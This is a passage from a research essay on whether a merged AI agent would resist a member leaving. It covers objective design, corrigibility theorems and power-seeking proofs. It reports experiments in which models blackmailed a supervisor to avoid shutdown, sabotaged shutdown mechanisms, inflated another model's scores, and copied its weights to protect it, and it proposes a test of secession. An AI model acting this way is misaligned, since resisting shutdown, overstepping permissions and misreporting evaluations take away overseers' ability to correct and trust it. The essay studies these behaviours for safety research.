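Suppose blocking has no other disadvantage and one act of blocking keeps C forever. K then has to exceed Lγ/(1 − γ). With the own-output reward, K must be more than 25 theorems when γ is 0.5, 225 when it is 0.9, and 2,475 when it is 0.99. No fixed K is enough for every γ. If the objective instead subtracts k for every year in which the joint agent holds C against its will, starting at once, the total penalty is k/(1 − γ). This exceeds the loss whenever k is greater than Lγ. A yearly penalty of 25 theorems is therefore enough at any γ, and the members can set it without knowing how patient the agent will be.

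A bounded objective makes this even easier. If the joint agent gets 1 for completing its task and 0 for failing, no secession can lower its score by more than 1, so any K above 1 is enough, even for A's exit from the task that needs 70 units. But K has to be larger if it is unclear what counts as blocking. If the joint agent thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that a certain delay counts, K has to be ten times as large to deter it.

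The members could forbid blocking, which amounts to an infinite K. Krakovna and colleagues consider strict constraints too inflexible as a general way to prevent side effects. An agent that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, however much its owner wants one. A finite penalty can stop it from breaking a vase and still let it break eggs. A ban only on blocking exits would be less restrictive, but it would still stop the joint agent from delaying C's exit for an hour to prevent a fire.

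Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, worked out the necessary weights for a related problem, an AI assistant that should let humans shut it down. Its objective adds up five terms with decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. They reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The impact term is an extension of attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything. The task's utility lies between −B and B. For a single decision, the weights must also satisfy

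α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

where c is a constant between −1 and 0. If B is 1 and c is −0.5, for example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 work. Waiting for approval then counts ten times as much as the task.

Nayebi's theorem about a series of decisions is much harder to apply because it requires certain safety margins, calculated from differences between the weights, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. With the weights in decreasing order, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that sum, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. No choice of weights meets it for a patient agent, although Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. Such an agent might still behave well, since the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The yearly penalty on blocking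 an exit puts no such limit on γ because it only has to outweigh one known loss.

The joint agent's objective could also compensate it for the exit. Nayebi mentions utility indifference, an approach to shutdown that Armstrong proposed in 2010. Applied to secession, it would credit the joint agent with exactly what it loses when C leaves, which is 225 theorems if γ is 0.9. The joint agent would then be indifferent to the exit, although it would still prove 25 fewer theorems a year. The credit has to be accurate, because if it were 240 theorems, the joint agent would gain 15 by driving C out. Nayebi objects that the approach removes some incentives to resist shutdown but doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that systems it builds will behave the same way.

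*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no final value on its own preservation, has a version that accepts updates. Under a further condition, an agent with that version can otherwise act as it would have with the original goal. This might help if C's exit only changed the joint agent's goal, for example by removing C's interests from it. But C also takes 25 units, and accepting a change of goal doesn't replace them.

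### Verdicts

The table gives the verdict on each objective when C leaves with 25 of the joint agent's 100 units.

| Objective | When C's exit is a loss | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assets under the agent's control | Always | Falls from 100 to 75 |
| The agent's own output | If C's units were contributing | Falls by 25 theorems a year, or more with a pooling gain |
| A result in the world | If C contributes less after leaving | No loss if C still proves 25 new theorems; a gain if it proves more |
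| A task that needs exactly 70 units | If fewer than 70 remain | No loss from C's exit; A's exit is fatal |
| The greatest chance of completing a task that needs an uncertain number of units | If C's units might be needed | Chance falls from 100 to 75 percent if the task needs 60 to 80 units |
| A task finished as soon as possible | If C's units speed up the work | Largest loss at moderate patience |
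| Attainable utility preservation, where doing nothing lets C go | If the task reward falls | Loss remains, but blocking the exit carries a penalty |
| Attainable utility preservation with a starting-state baseline | Whenever C's exit changes what the agent could achieve, unless a gain in task reward outweighs the penalty | Penalty adds to any loss of task reward |
| Options for their own sake | If the exit closes more options than it opens | Falls from 2 to 1.58 bits |
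| Own output, with a penalty for blocking an exit | If C's units were contributing | Loss remains, but a yearly penalty of 25 theorems makes blocking not worthwhile |
| Own output, with exact compensation for an exit | Never | Indifferent, though output falls |

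## What is known about trained systems

The conclusions so far take the joint agent's objective as given. But developers build today's most capable AI systems by training a neural network, rewarding some of its behaviour rather than writing in an objective, and they can only partly tell what it ends up pursuing. Two results extend the theory of power-seeking towards trained systems, and experiments since 2025 have tested how language models behave when they stand to lose something.

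### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy, which few trained systems do outside small problems. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restates the definition for a decision-making procedure whose choices depend on some rewards. The procedure is retargetable from action X to action Y if, whenever the rewards make it favour X, they can be shuffled so that it favours Y. If n different shuffles always have this effect, and no two of them ever produce the same result, then in every orbit (the set of all arrangements of the same rewards), at least n times as many arrangements favour Y as favour X.

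An invented example shows why the procedure needn't be optimal. A joint agent can keep C and pursue one of four projects, or let C go and pursue a fifth. It picks the project with the highest reward 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the five at random. If the fifth project has the highest reward, the agent will probably let C go. If we swap that reward with any of the other four, it will probably keep C. Each arrangement of rewards that favours letting C go therefore has four counterparts that favour keeping it, so the agent will probably keep C in four fifths of arrangements, even though it sometimes chooses at random.

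Turner adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, which makes sense because developers want to use the same process for many tasks. But the theorem still gives every arrangement equal weight, so Thorstad's objection to permuted rewards applies here too.

### A trained agent in a new situation

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal during training, which they treat as a reward function, though not necessarily the one its developers used. They count only the reward functions that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and call these the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent rewarded for reaching the coin could equally have learned to reach the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

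Now suppose the agent enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards in unvisited states never affected its training, so swapping them turns one training-compatible goal into another. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other state repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to that other state, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, then

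reward of shutdown ≥ V × reward of the other state

If shutdown is optimal and V is above 1, the shutdown state must have the higher reward, because no reward is negative. If we swap the two rewards, an agent that stays on can collect the higher one V times, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals.

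V depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. A state that the agent reaches after five steps and revisits every five steps has a V of about 1.6 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.6 when γ is 0.8.

Krakovna and Kramar don't discuss secession, but we can apply their argument to a joint agent that trained only with A, B and C as members and now faces C's first notice to leave. If C's exit would end the joint agent, their result applies directly. If there are four states in which the agent could continue indefinitely, keeping the merger together is optimal for at least 80 percent of the goals compatible with its training.

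Usually, though, the joint agent carries on with A and B. The proof then fails because it relies on the agent visiting the shutdown state only once. Swapping rewards can now turn a goal that favours keeping C into one that favours letting C go, or the reverse. In the earlier example, a patient agent had four end states with C and three without. If none of the seven came up in training, letting C go is still best for 3/7 of the goals.

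A joint agent is harder to assess if it experienced secessions in training, for example if its developers rewarded it for letting members go. If C's exit leads back to states the agent saw in training, the result doesn't apply, because we can no longer swap those states' rewards freely. If C's exit leads only to new states, the argument depends on treating all the earlier secessions as irrelevant.

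Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that training does constrain what leading AI systems do in new states, because they learn general features. Similarly, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one, because they know what snakes and theft are.

He is probably right about systems trained on a wide range of situations, but they can still learn the wrong feature, as the CoinRun agent did. Suppose every member that left during training took 25 units or fewer. The joint agent may have learned to honour exit requests, or it may have learned to let members go when it can spare them. Both goals fit its training, and they lead to different behaviour only when A wants to leave with 50 units. Developers could rule out the second goal by including costly exits in the training.

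*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines a related question, how easily an agent that doesn't resist shutdown could start resisting it. The paper models shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave, so its model would also have to change to cover a joint agent that carries on after a member secedes.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a proof, not an observation of trained agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that it replaces one idealisation, that agents are optimal, with another, that they learn some training-compatible goal. Only experiments can show how trained agents behave.

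### Instrumental reasoning in written answers

InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 76 written scenarios that invite a language model to do things such as evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning towards such actions.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to study whether training by reward makes such reasoning more common. They tested 16 versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its training. The share of instrumental answers was 25.0 percent after the model learned from example answers, and 38.2 percent after it then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. In the final stage, the model was trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. The share peaked at 46.1 percent early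 in that stage and ended at 11.8 percent.

In this model, more training by reward didn't steadily increase instrumental reasoning. A larger model in the same family also ended lower, at 22.4 percent compared with 35.5 percent after the first stage. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average and 55 percent at the peak. The decline remained after Alparslan and colleagues statistically controlled for the harmful wording of some scenarios.

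Instructions can have a much larger effect. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the benchmark on Qwen3 models with one of two short instructions added to the prompt. The first was to prioritize its objective and preserve its ability to act, and the second was to be transparent and accept being overridden. One of the larger models gave instrumental answers 81.7 percent of the time with the first instruction and 2.8 percent with the second.

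A model that changes this much on request may just be playing a role described in the prompt, so a high score is weak evidence that it has instrumental goals of its own.

### Shortcuts in simulated workplaces

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what models do rather than what they write. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service within its budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. Each task came in eight versions, which differed in ways such as how clear the rules were, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure worked.

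The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Ambiguous instructions are less likely to explain the shortcuts here than in many other tests, because most versions stated the rules clearly. The large effect of blocking the official procedure fits the idea that agents break rules when they can't finish a task otherwise. If this carries over to secession, a joint agent would be most likely to mind C's exit when it can't finish its task without C's share. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call the action "instrumental" without claiming to know its cause. The shortcuts were also rare, so the results give only limited support to Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide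 range of agents will actually pursue what is useful to them.

### Models that face shutdown

In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and would shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind later found that results like this depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the risk fell almost to nothing.

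Schlatter and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test, which Thorstad describes. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent.

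The models may have been trying to finish the job they were given. A DeepMind team tested this explanation on three leading models by making the instructions clearer. Resistance disappeared when the team told the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them, although this should have increased resistance in a model with a strong drive to survive. Ambiguous instructions are therefore the best explanation for most of the resistance in this test.

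A model may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and let the model verify the sender's signature before it responded. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks and one set of real conversations with developers.

With the check available, models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the task set. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent on any set. In an earlier run without the check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5 percent and Fable 5's was 23.0 percent.

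Uncertainty about the sender therefore explains much but not all of the resistance. In the developer conversations, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these cases made up less than 1 percent of all responses. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations don't establish a model's real motive.

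The same uncertainty would complicate a test of secession. Without a signature check, Qwen ignored all 32 fake shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files and query results, but it also ignored many genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored genuine requests, but it obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. A forged exit request could trick a joint agent into giving away 25 units, so pausing to check C's request wouldn't show that it objects to C leaving.

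### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), which Fortune (2026) describes as a working paper, reports an experiment about losing another agent. According to Kahn, seven leading models had to evaluate another model or manage the server that held its weights. If they did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told them to prevent the shutdown.

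All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. Some inflated its scores, interfered with the shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97 percent. The prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal, so DeepMind's explanation of the blackmail results doesn't cover these results.

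Potter and colleagues don't know why the models did this. They suggest role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, or a genuine motive to preserve other models. The scenarios were set in a fictional AI company, which gives more reason to suspect role-play. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when it ran in software that companies use for real agents.

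*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with their original set-up. The 99.7 percent figure may therefore not describe the current version of the model.

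The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. The protection could reflect imitation of human loyalty to colleagues or a general reluctance to cause harm, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

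Usefulness explains the results less well, because all seven models gave some protection to partners that had been uncooperative, and protecting any partner went against the assigned task. The models did protect trusted partners more, which would make sense if they expected help in return.

Even if these models are attached to their partners, they may not mind a secession. The partner in the experiment faces shutdown or deletion, whereas C would survive secession and may want to leave. A model that cares about C might therefore help it go.

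### A test of secession itself

These experiments differ from secession in what is lost:

| Test | What the model might lose |
|---|---|
| InstrumentalEval | Nothing, because it only writes an answer |
| *Instrumental Choices* | The chance to finish a task, and in some tasks a budget or machine |
| Shutdown tests | Its own continued operation, and with it the chance to finish |
| Peer preservation | Another model that it doesn't need for its task |

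None of these studies involves a joint agent whose member leaves and takes resources the agent was using for a shared objective. A test of secession would also have to distinguish the effect of losing those resources from the effect of attachment to the member.

One possible design gives a language model 100 credits of compute, with 50 from A and 25 each from B and C. Each credit completes one task, and each completed task earns a point. Before work starts, the experimenter announces one of three changes:

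- C leaves and takes its 25 credits.
- C leaves, but its credits stay in the pool.
- C stays, but 25 credits disappear.

The model then states the most points it would pay to prevent the change, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is at or below this limit, the model pays it and the change doesn't happen. C has agreed in advance to stay on these terms. The model does best by stating its true limit, because the stated limit determines whether it pays but not how much.

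The experimenter runs the test once with 100 tasks to complete and once with only 60, for which 75 credits are plenty. In the table of verdicts, the first version is closest to an agent that values its own output, and the second to a task that needs a fixed number of units. Suppose one model cares only about its score, while another also values C's company at 10 points. They should state these limits:

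| Change | Score only, 100 tasks | Score only, 60 tasks | Score and C, 100 tasks | Score and C, 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C leaves with its credits | 25 | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| C leaves, credits stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C stays, credits disappear | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The middle row isolates attachment, and the bottom row the loss of resources. Asking for a price also gives more information than counting refusals, because at the 5.1 percent rate in *Instrumental Choices*, 168 runs of one model would produce only about nine cases.

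The experimenter could give the model a lasting stake in the pool by running ten 100-task projects in a row with it. Before the first project, a model that only maximizes its score should then sacrifice up to 250 points to keep C's credits, but only up to 25 before the last.

Further versions could test rival explanations. A signed exit request and a statement that C is free to leave would reduce ambiguity. Replacing C with a human contractor who owns the same credits would show whether any attachment is specific to AIs. If the limit in the middle row rises when the experimenter says that C will be deleted after leaving, the model is probably protecting C's existence more than C's membership. Varying how strongly the prompt emphasizes the score would show how much the model is following that cue.

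Even then, the model would have received its objective in a prompt. Biyani and colleagues note the same limit in their own tests, which can't show how a model would pursue goals it acquired in training. A more demanding experiment would train three agents separately, merge them into a successor with a joint objective, and continue training two copies of it. One copy would never encounter a secession, and the other would have to let members with small shares leave. Both would then face A's exit with 50 units. If the second copy let A go even though this left it unable to finish its work, it would probably have learned to honour exit requests. If it released only the members it could spare, it would have learned only to allow exits that left it able to finish.
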